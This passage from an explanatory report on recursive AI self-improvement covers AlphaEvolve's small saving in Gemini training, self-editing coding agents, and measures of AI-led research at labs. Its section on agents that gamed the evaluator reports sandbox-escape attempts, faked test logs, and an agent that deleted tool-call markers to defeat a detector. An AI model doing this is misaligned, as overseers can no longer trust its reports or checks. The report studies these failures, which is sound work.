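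As *s* grows, the saving approaches *f* but never exceeds it. A kernel that took no time at all would save 4 to 5 per cent of the original training time, and AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that saving. Another 23 per cent speed-up of the same kernel would save only about 0.8 per cent of the original training time. Further gains must increasingly come from other parts of the training process. Whether many such small gains could compound is a separate question.

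The faster kernel shortens training without changing what the model learns. A 100-day training run now takes 99 days, and the model becomes more capable only if Google uses the extra day for more training or experiments.

Even then, the direct effect is small. If doubling the computation lowered a model's error by 5 per cent, for instance, 1 per cent more computation would lower it by about 0.07 per cent. Nobody using the model would notice the difference, but the saving is worth having when a run occupies thousands of expensive chips.

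### Scheduling, circuits and attention

Google DeepMind reported three other engineering results in 2025. An early version of AlphaEvolve worked on Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has plenty of processor capacity, or the other way round, and whatever is left over goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the existing rule for ranking machines into a very short one:

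score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3. If it would take 90 per cent of the processor capacity and 10 per cent of the memory, the score is about −10. The second score is lower because a machine that runs out of one resource can't use what is left of the other.

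The researchers scored candidate rules in a simulator built from records of past workloads, then tested the best one on recent, unseen workloads. After Google adopted the rule everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the kernel because it explicitly includes measurements after deployment. The rule may also save more computing than the kernel. By a rough estimate, it does unless training Gemini uses more than 70 per cent of Google's capacity.

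The chip result was more modest. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked. The software that later turns such a design into a physical layout independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve mainly found it earlier in the design process.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the parts of a text to one another. The kernel became 32 per cent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15 per cent faster. Random tests checked each proposal, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The kernel belonged to a model already in use, so the gain made that model cheaper to run but did not speed up training.

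The tiling work left the Gemini kernel's arithmetic unchanged, so it is unrelated to AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the 48-step method had much practical value. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so multiplying matrices of real numbers this way could require from 50 to 144 multiplications.

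The way AlphaEvolve found this method is more relevant to self-improvement. It started with a standard search procedure that used the Adam optimiser. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve altered the optimiser, the starting values and the error measure, so it improved how a program learns as well as how fast it runs. Similar changes to Gemini's training could make Gemini more capable, but the tiling heuristic was not such a change.

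### Did AlphaEvolve improve Gemini 2.5 Pro?

The white paper's account of the kernel does not support the more specific claim that AlphaEvolve improved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had announced in March 2025. Novikov and colleagues report the 1 per cent saving in training "Gemini", without a version number, and name only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro as the models that AlphaEvolve used. The launch post also refers simply to Gemini.

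The link between AlphaEvolve and Gemini 2.5 seems to be inferred from dates. *AI Improves at Self-improving*, a video made within days of the announcement, correctly identified Gemini 2.0 as the model that wrote the code. But its presenter also thought it quite possible that Google had already used AlphaEvolve's results to train Gemini 2.5, because the company had been using the system internally for about a year.

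That guess is about distillation, in which engineers would train a new model on the good programs AlphaEvolve had found, so that it could produce similar work without a long search. Distillation would put the gains into the new model's weights and could make that model more capable. Novikov and colleagues call it "a natural next step", which suggests they had not yet done it.

The kernel could have been deployed in time for Gemini 2.5's training, but there is little evidence that it was. Google did not publish the date the heuristic went into production. Gemini 2.0 became public only in December 2024, which would have left little time to find the heuristic and deploy it before the main training of 2.5 ended, though Google's own staff had the models earlier.

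Google has confirmed that the heuristic is in production and makes Gemini's training faster. Even if the company trained Gemini 2.5 Pro with it, the run probably finished about 1 per cent sooner, so the large improvement in ability between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 would still need another explanation.

### Later uses

By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year in public, describes it as a standard tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of data that a computer expects to need again soon. This work had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent.

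Jeff Dean, then Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described one AlphaEvolve circuit as so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it directly into its next TPUs. Dean gave no figures, and it is unclear whether he meant the circuit in the white paper. If he did, "counterintuitive" overstates the change, which removed unneeded bits.

Some outside companies got larger gains from AlphaEvolve than the 1 per cent reported for Gemini. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and also improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, sped up the training and running of its models of the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. These companies probably had more room for improvement than Google, whose engineers had spent years tuning Gemini's kernels.

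Google DeepMind also lists work on the building blocks of neural networks and generating synthetic training data. Unlike tiling, either could affect what a model learns. But the account does not link them to any specific Gemini model or include a new figure for Gemini's training, so the 1 per cent figure from 2025 remains the only published measure of this loop.

### How far the Gemini case is recursive

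The tiling heuristic is an unusual product because it is part of the machinery used to train the next Gemini, which can then run inside AlphaEvolve. As with Salvaggio, whether the improver changed therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. If the improver is only AlphaEvolve's loop and the Gemini models inside it, the heuristic did not change it. If the improver also includes the process that trains those models, AlphaEvolve made one part of it slightly faster.

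On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve also evolved programs that search for solutions, instead of evolving the solutions directly. Each program started from the best solution so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. Early programs were good at making large improvements to poor solutions, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. These programs improved the search for mathematical objects, but AlphaEvolve did not use them to rewrite its own search.

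Later training runs can use the heuristic because it is in production, so the gain persists in the tools rather than in the model's weights.

The evidence is weakest on whether the successor then improves faster with the same amount of computing. A direct test would run AlphaEvolve twice from the same starting heuristic and with equal computing, once with the older Gemini model and once with the newer one. The white paper includes no such comparison. The test with a small model suggests that the newer model would do better, but mostly because of Google's other improvements to Gemini. Cutting training time by 1 per cent would make no difference to the result if the model were otherwise identical.

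People made most of the important decisions. They picked the kernel, wrote the evaluator, provided the first program and decided to put the result into production. Novikov and colleagues say that people define what to solve and AlphaEvolve works out how. Within those limits, AlphaEvolve ran by itself for thousands of steps, more than EURISKO could manage without Lenat's morning inspections.

Novikov and colleagues call the kernel's deployment "a novel instance" of Gemini optimising its own training. The description is fair if it means that a leading language model helped to speed up the training of its successors. Google's earlier Lion optimiser also came from an evolutionary search, but that search did not use the models later trained with Lion. The phrase "its own training" is a little misleading, since Gemini 2.0 could only speed up later runs. In 2021, Metz and colleagues had already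 created a much tighter loop by having optimisers train one another, though on small tasks.

In the white paper, project co-leader Matej Balog and the other researchers call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve takes months. AlphaEvolve can test thousands of programs in days within a run, but the slow step is training a new Gemini, and a faster tiling heuristic shortens that by 1 per cent at most.

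One could reasonably describe AlphaEvolve as genetic programming with a better mutation operator. It has a population, parents, variation and an evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues place it in that tradition. But its operator gets better whenever Google trains a better model, whereas crossover used no more knowledge in 2016 than it had in 1992. So far, nearly all the improvement in the operator has come from outside the loop. Distillation could change this, because a model trained on AlphaEvolve's discoveries might propose better edits in the next round.

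Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that Google had published too little for anyone to judge the system. He found the savings in scheduling and training impressive, but wanted to know how many hours people had spent, how many settings they had tried and how much computing each result had required. He also pointed out that the team had published the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record but not the 37 or more on which it did not.

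These omissions matter for the kernel as well. If the search took a few days of computing, a 1 per cent saving on Gemini's training would make up for it almost immediately. If it followed months of unsuccessful attempts on other kernels, the net gain would be smaller and the human share of the work larger. Davis did not discuss self-improvement, but the information he asked for is needed to establish fully which decisions people still made.

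There is now evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful in science outside mathematics, though Davis saw none in June 2025. A year after the launch, Google DeepMind reported that it had helped reduce errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent and had designed quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the previous error.

Robert Lange, a researcher at the Japanese company Sakana AI, argued in Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026) that systems like AlphaEvolve optimise solutions to fixed problems, whereas real scientific progress requires the problems to evolve too. Lange himself works on a similar system, Shinka Evolve.

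The choice of problem matters because the saving from a faster kernel depends on its share of training time. Making an operation that takes 40 per cent of training time 5 per cent faster would save 1.9 per cent, nearly twice as much as AlphaEvolve saved with a much larger speed-up of a smaller part. AlphaEvolve could not identify such opportunities, since it worked only on the program and the measure it was given. Google's engineers had to know how long each part of training took, which parts might still be made faster, and what they could test automatically.

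## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

AlphaEvolve improved the programs people gave it, but it did not change its own loop, which Google's engineers had written. Other researchers let language models rewrite the loop itself. This revived the idea behind meta-genetic programming, with a language model making the edits instead of random mutation. These agents judge each change to their code by testing it, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof that the change would help.

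Most agents that rewrite their own code change only their scaffold, not the language model's weights. A new scaffold is ready to test as soon as the agent has written it, without the expensive training run that a new model needs. However, the agent is still limited to what its model can do with better tools and instructions.

### STOP, a program that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short "seed improver". It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is also a program, it can be its own input. It then needs a score for improvers, and the researchers used the average score of the programs an improver produces:

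*û*(*I*) = average over tasks of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*))

Here *s* is the starting program for a task and *u* is that task's score. In each round, the current improver looks for a better one, which then carries out the next round:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁)

The main task was a harder variant of Edmonds's parity problem. A hidden subset of ten bits determines whether each example counts as odd or even, some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new examples. The average score on unseen examples rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3 per cent.

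GPT-3.5's ideas were often sensible, but its code was too crude or wrong. One of its improvers replaced random pieces of text in whatever program it received. This did little harm to a short solution but ruined a longer program such as the improver itself. When most proposals made a program worse, an improver that returned its input unchanged could score best, and progress stopped. Edmonds's copiers had taken over for the same reason. More rounds therefore seem to help only if the model is good enough that its edits don't usually damage the improver.

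GPT-4 was above the threshold, and its improvers used established search methods such as keeping several of the best attempts and expanding each one. An improver that had evolved on the parity task also outperformed the seed on five other tasks. It scored 75.1 per cent on a well-known logic problem, against 21.2 for the seed, but only 22.1 against 20.6 on a facility-placement problem.

The improver got better at improving programs under limits on its calls to the model, although this doesn't count the computation used to find it. It is less clear whether it also got better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the two skills need not go together, and their score measures only the first.

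### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept one improver at a time, so a bad round could spoil all the later ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept an archive of every version that still worked. The first entry was a simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

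1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of test tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. Even poor agents keep some chance.

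Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the request, which produces a child.

The system tests the child on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, it tests the strongest agents on another 140. A child that runs and can edit code joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent.

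SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. On the whole of Polyglot it rose less, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some drop is likely when a search picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, so the SWE-bench figure may also be too high.

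The useful changes were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to replace part of a file without rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues ran two main ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed. In the first, the starting agent made every edit. The second had no archive, so each round built on the latest working version. They also tested a version that always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent of the next one.

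| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version with a fixed editor is the control that Edmonds's experiment lacked. Comparing it with the full system suggests that letting improved agents do the editing added 10 or 11 points. The improved agents also seem to have been better editors, since 51.3 per cent of the full system's new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, against 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made the edits.

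All the runs had the same number of rounds, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run of either main ablation cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. The fixed editor's gains did taper off early, which supports their argument, but they do not report a run in which it had the full $22,000.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. The evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The scaffold evolved for Polyglot with a weaker model, o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent, perhaps because it made up for weaknesses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have.

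### Why the best agent may be a poor parent

Always choosing the highest-scoring agent did little better than never updating the editor. The best agent on SWE-bench also had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a stricter search would have discarded them.

Wang, Piekos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that an agent's score on a coding benchmark is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore rates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

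Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 and 21. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. If the clade score is the share of all these attempts that succeeded, A scores 75 out of 180, or 42 per cent, and B scores 93 out of 180, or 52 per cent. A search based on individual scores would favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B.

This credits an edit for improvements that appear generations later, which Edmonds's and Teller's scores could not do. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with access to the true clade scores could, under certain assumptions, simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the search has to estimate each agent's score from its existing descendants, and a new agent has none.

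The clade score improves the improver in the wider sense, but people designed it. Although the agents can edit their own code, they cannot edit the rule used to choose between them.

### Hyperagents, where the improver is editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its benchmarks testing the same skill, coding, that it uses to edit itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code as a result. The step in which o1 suggested improvements was also fixed, and the instructions for that step were specific to coding.

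*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and decides for itself what to change.

The hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. On new test tasks, their median scores were 0.710 and 0.372. When the meta agent was kept in its original form, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand to each field scored 0.590 and 0.348, but the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant in either field. On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. So far, making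 the improver editable has mainly saved people the work of adapting the system to each new field.

The most important experiment tested whether the improver had learned anything general. Zhang and colleagues took evolved hyperagents from the first two fields and gave them a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The test score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. They defined a measure called improvement@50:

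improvement@50 = test score of the best of 50 new agents − test score of the starting agent

The system uses separate validation tasks to pick the best new agent. The meta agent cannot change during these 50 rounds, so the measure reflects only how well it improves other agents.

| Carried over from the earlier fields | Median improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
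| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is very close to a test of the old and new improvers on an equal budget, because only the meta agent was carried over, while the starting task agent and the number of rounds stayed the same. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing, so earlier practice alone was not enough. The evolved meta agents had built their own tools for tracking scores and a memory of past attempts. In that memory, one agent noted that version 55 was accurate but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine them.

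The 0.630 result is the best evidence so far that a self-editing system built on a language model improved the part of itself that makes improvements, but the gain is smaller than that number suggests. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. Part of the 0.630 comes from fixing the format, and nobody knows how much. The budget counts new agents but not the computation used to evolve the meta agent.

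A longer run, in which the meta agents could keep changing, supports the same conclusion. Earlier experience gave the evolved hyperagents an initial advantage, but after 200 rounds they reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The experiment also did not test whether an improved improver helps produce its own next improvement, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* requires. Such a test would give the old and new meta agents equal budgets to improve a meta agent, then compare the results. Zhang and colleagues state that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

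### EvoX and Dream-RSI adapt the search

Two other systems from 2026 leave the agent unchanged but change how it searches. In systems like AlphaEvolve, someone has to decide which earlier solutions the model sees and what kind of change it should make. The best choice can vary during a run. For example, small refinements may work well at first, until only a different approach would help.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, let a language model rewrite this strategy. EvoX starts with a simple strategy that samples at random, uses it for a number of steps and measures the rise in the best score. If the rise is too small, the model writes a new strategy, based on how earlier ones performed and what the population now looks like. EvoX rates each strategy by

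*J* = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × log(1 + *s*₀)/√*W*

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the best scores before and after, and *W* is the number of steps. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting point. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts about three times as much as one from 0.20 to 0.25.

With 100 steps per problem, EvoX did better than three comparable open systems on most of nearly 200 tasks. Its median score on 172 competitive programming problems was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of the others. Those systems differ from EvoX in more than their strategies, so a case study in signal processing is a more direct comparison. In that study, results with a fixed strategy improved quickly and then stalled, while EvoX's results kept improving within the same 100-step limit. The 100 steps do not include the model calls that write new strategies. EvoX also starts each problem with no record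 of past strategies, so a good strategy found on one problem does not help with the next.

Judging a strategy takes many steps, which is why stacked levels of genetic programming needed so much computation. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this work by replaying old searches. Suppose a search has made ten attempts on each of ten branches and found its best solution at the end of one branch. A strategy that tries each branch three times and then continues only with the most promising might have found the same solution in 37 attempts instead of 100. The system can check this from its records without making a new attempt. It tests many strategies this way and uses the best in the next real search.

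A replay contains only what the earlier search found, so it cannot show where an untried path would have led. It is better suited to finding waste than new ideas.

The fixed-strategy baseline used the same agent, evaluator, starting policy and limits per round as Dream-RSI. Dream-RSI matched the baseline's final speed on two of four GPU kernels with 1.79 and 2.43 times fewer attempts. On the other two, it found kernels 1.44 and 2.09 times as fast as the baseline's with a similar number of attempts. Of its three results in mathematics, one was better than the baseline's, one was equal and one was slightly worse.

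With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Dream-RSI cut the average running time of programs that solve a common statistical problem from 3,587 to 2,931 milliseconds, and it used 317 attempts instead of 550. The average was misleading because the whole gain came from one of six datasets, and Dream-RSI's program was slower on the other five. With another Gemini model, its program was faster on five of the six.

Dream-RSI also raised a coding agent's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5 to 80.9 per cent by changing the agent's scaffold. Zheng and colleagues did not run the fixed-strategy baseline on this benchmark because they estimated that it would cost more than $100,000. The budgets in the other experiments include only attempts at the task, not the work of writing and replaying policies.

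### What the agents could not change

Each of these systems could edit a different part of its improver, within outer rules that people had set.

| System | What it could rewrite | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The whole improver | Model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent | Model, diagnosis step, archive, choice of parent, benchmarks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent | Clade score, rule for choosing parents |
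| Hyperagents | The task agent and meta agent | Model, choice of parent in the main experiments, evaluation |
| EvoX | The search strategy | Evaluator, rules for rating and replacing strategies |
| Dream-RSI | The exploration policy | Models, evaluator, scoring of replays |

Zhang and colleagues kept the outer rules of the hyperagents fixed partly for stability and safety. In the earlier paper, they also estimated that evolving the Darwin Gödel Machine's outer loop could take exponentially more computation.

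### Agents that gamed the evaluator

Even a fixed evaluator can have flaws, and a search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to exploit them. In an early version of STOP, one program achieved an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent. It had returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which can make the scoring code compare every prediction with every label. With 20 examples, that would mean 400 comparisons, and if half of them matched, the code would divide 200 by 20 and report 1,000 per cent.

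When the researchers did not strictly enforce the cap on model calls, STOP's search also selected improvers that ignored it, because those programs performed better. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new improvers, and 0.42 per cent of them tried to run code outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. A written warning did not reduce the rate. Comments in the code gave reasons such as efficiency, so these attempts may have been careless simplification.

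In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model made up a log showing that all the tests had passed. The log stayed in its context, and the model later proceeded as if the tests had run.

Zhang and colleagues used the machine to fix this fault in a separate run of 150 rounds. Their code put markers around every real use of a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. Scores ran from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 without disabling the detection, partly through methods for removing invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, because it had deleted the code that wrote the markers and the detector could no longer catch imitated calls.

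The agent had been told to leave the markers alone and could not see the detector. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the detector. EURISKO's H59 had exploited a record in much the same way. Sakana AI credits the discovery of the cheating to the archive, which recorded every change.

The main coding results look sounder. The model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have written answers into the agents, but the researchers found none. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark it had not trained on, from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, which memorised answers could not explain.

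### The plateau argument

Even without cheating, the evaluator may limit how far a system can improve. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group based mainly at Cambridge, argue that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. The loop keeps whatever scores higher, so once the leading agents all score about the same, it has no basis for choosing among them and the search continues without direction.

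This can happen well before any agent gets full marks. Suppose one agent can solve 90 per cent of all possible tasks and another 92 per cent, and both take a test of 60 tasks. If their results are independent, the better agent will score higher only about six times in ten. Reliably telling which is better would take around 1,600 tasks, and more if the gap were smaller.

Iacob and colleagues saw such a stall in their own long runs with fixed evaluation. Fixed evaluation is a less convincing explanation for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which levelled off at 39 per cent on SWE-bench when its editor was fixed. The full system reached 50 per cent, so the test could still measure further improvement, and the fixed editor was the obstacle. The evaluator sets an upper limit, but a system may stop well below it for other reasons.

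The best evidence that the limit can move comes from the same group's Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its evaluators along with its agents. It keeps the evaluator fixed between set checkpoints so that scores are comparable. At each checkpoint, the system compares rival evaluators on examples with known answers. If one is clearly better, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system erases the old evaluator's scores.

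*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote research papers and AI reviewers judged them. With a fixed evaluator, the best writer got 21.8 per cent of its papers past a panel of four reviewers, after a search that used 42.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). With evolving evaluators, a writer reached 38.8 per cent after a search that used 44.6 million tokens. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but without that reviewer the rate still rose from about 26 to 42 per cent. The paper also reports an evolved grader that beat fixed baselines and needed a third of the search resources used by the rival method.

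The budgets in the writing experiment were nearly equal, so a better evaluator probably made the search more productive. It is unclear whether the papers were better, because the judges were language models, and in the group's tests such reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Progress also slowed again, with five times as many tokens raising acceptance only from 38.8 to 40.5 per cent.

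Mathematical proofs were harder. After 37.9 million tokens, the system's prover scored 3.73 out of 7, the same score that a prover evolved with a fixed evaluator reached after 21.5 million tokens. The system's prover reached 4.33 after 88 million tokens, but there was no fixed-evaluator run of that length to compare it with. A prover designed by people scored lower, at 4.07, but produced more complete proofs.

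Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design also has a limit. Every new evaluator must do well on the same fixed set of known answers, which keeps the standard from drifting but means the system can reward only what those answers measure. They hope to keep the known answers as a safeguard and add other goals, such as catching weak AI-written papers, though people would still have to choose those goals.

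## AI systems doing AI research in the laboratories, 2025 to 2026

AlphaEvolve's measured contribution to Gemini was a 1 per cent saving in training time, and the self-editing agents changed only scaffolds or search strategies. Building a successor also requires people to think of changes worth trying, write the code, run experiments on scarce chips, interpret the results and decide what goes into the next training run. By 2026 agents built on language models were doing most of the coding and some of the research at Anthropic, and other companies also reported heavy use. How much faster the whole process had become is harder to establish.

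Counting code or agent hours measures how much work the systems do, but not whether the work matters. Comparing test scores from one model to the next comes closer to measuring this, but the scores come late. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, pointed out in July that faster progress becomes visible only once a model has the new abilities. Someone must then separate AI's contribution from that of people and chips. METR also warned that reports of AI's contributions lean toward the successes.

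A controlled trial would give stronger evidence, but METR's trial comparing how fast software developers work with and without AI tools has become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR also could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

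### Who writes the code

Anthropic reported in a securities filing of October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

A given share of code written by Claude is compatible with almost any change in speed. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 10 and Claude writes 90, Claude's share is 90 per cent and output is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 900, the share is also 90 per cent, but output is ten times as large.

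Counting code per engineer avoids this problem, but agents may write longer programs than people would, or programs that nobody would have bothered with before. In the essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The filing's figure for the next quarter was over 45 times. The two counts may not be quite comparable, but no other evidence suggests that research at Anthropic became five times as fast between those quarters.

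Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes up 40 per cent of the week and an agent makes it eight times as fast, the week's work now takes

0.60 + 0.40/8 = 0.65

of a week. The researcher works about 1.5 times as fast overall. As with the Gemini kernel, the unchanged part of the work sets a ceiling, here about 1.7 times. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reported the same effect at Anthropic, where human review of code had already become the new bottleneck.

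In this example, though, the researcher would also merge only 1.5 times as much code. An eightfold rise means that people have changed what they do, by taking on projects that need more code or accepting longer code. In a METR note on what the rise implies, Kwa (2026) found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's effective output more than doubles under every standard economic model considered. Others at METR disagreed with the modelling, and Anthropic's own caveat gives reason to doubt that the new code is as good and as concise.

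### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, as opposed to how much code it writes. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things AI laboratories could report publicly: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing. Anthropic estimated the first using ratings from its own models. By this estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

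Campbell (2026) had some reason to put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If a person asks for a study and approves the plan while Claude does everything in between, two raters could reasonably disagree about who led it.

The share also depends on how the raters weight different pieces of work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 projects, and those 26 take two hours each while the other 74 take ten, its projects make up 26 per cent of the total but only about 7 per cent of the hours. Neither figure accounts for importance, and one idea that improves every later model may be worth more than all the others combined.

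Another weakness is that Claude models rated Claude's share. Iacob and colleagues' AI reviewers had favoured AI-written papers, and a similar bias could inflate the 26 per cent. But a steady bias can hardly explain a rise from under 1 per cent in six months, so the trend is more informative than the level, provided the raters and their method stayed the same.

Choosing the next step is closer to leading research than carrying out a set plan is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. This does not mean that Claude would direct a whole project better than researchers do, because the test covered only difficult points, which are probably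 where researchers most often choose badly.

OpenAI has published figures on how much work its AI agents do. Its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, whereas in June 2026 agents still did less work than people. The top tenth of its researchers by token use each use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at public prices. Both figures measure input, so an agent that spends a day on a useless experiment presumably adds as much to the count as one that finds an improvement.

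Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a comparable figure. Its public evidence is about particular components, such as the Gemini kernel. In 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected an automated AI researcher within a few years.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined records of benchmark scores, computation spent on training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly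 Redacted* (2026) explains that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

The published part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR's main estimate is that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic's models seem to have gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

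| Basis | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

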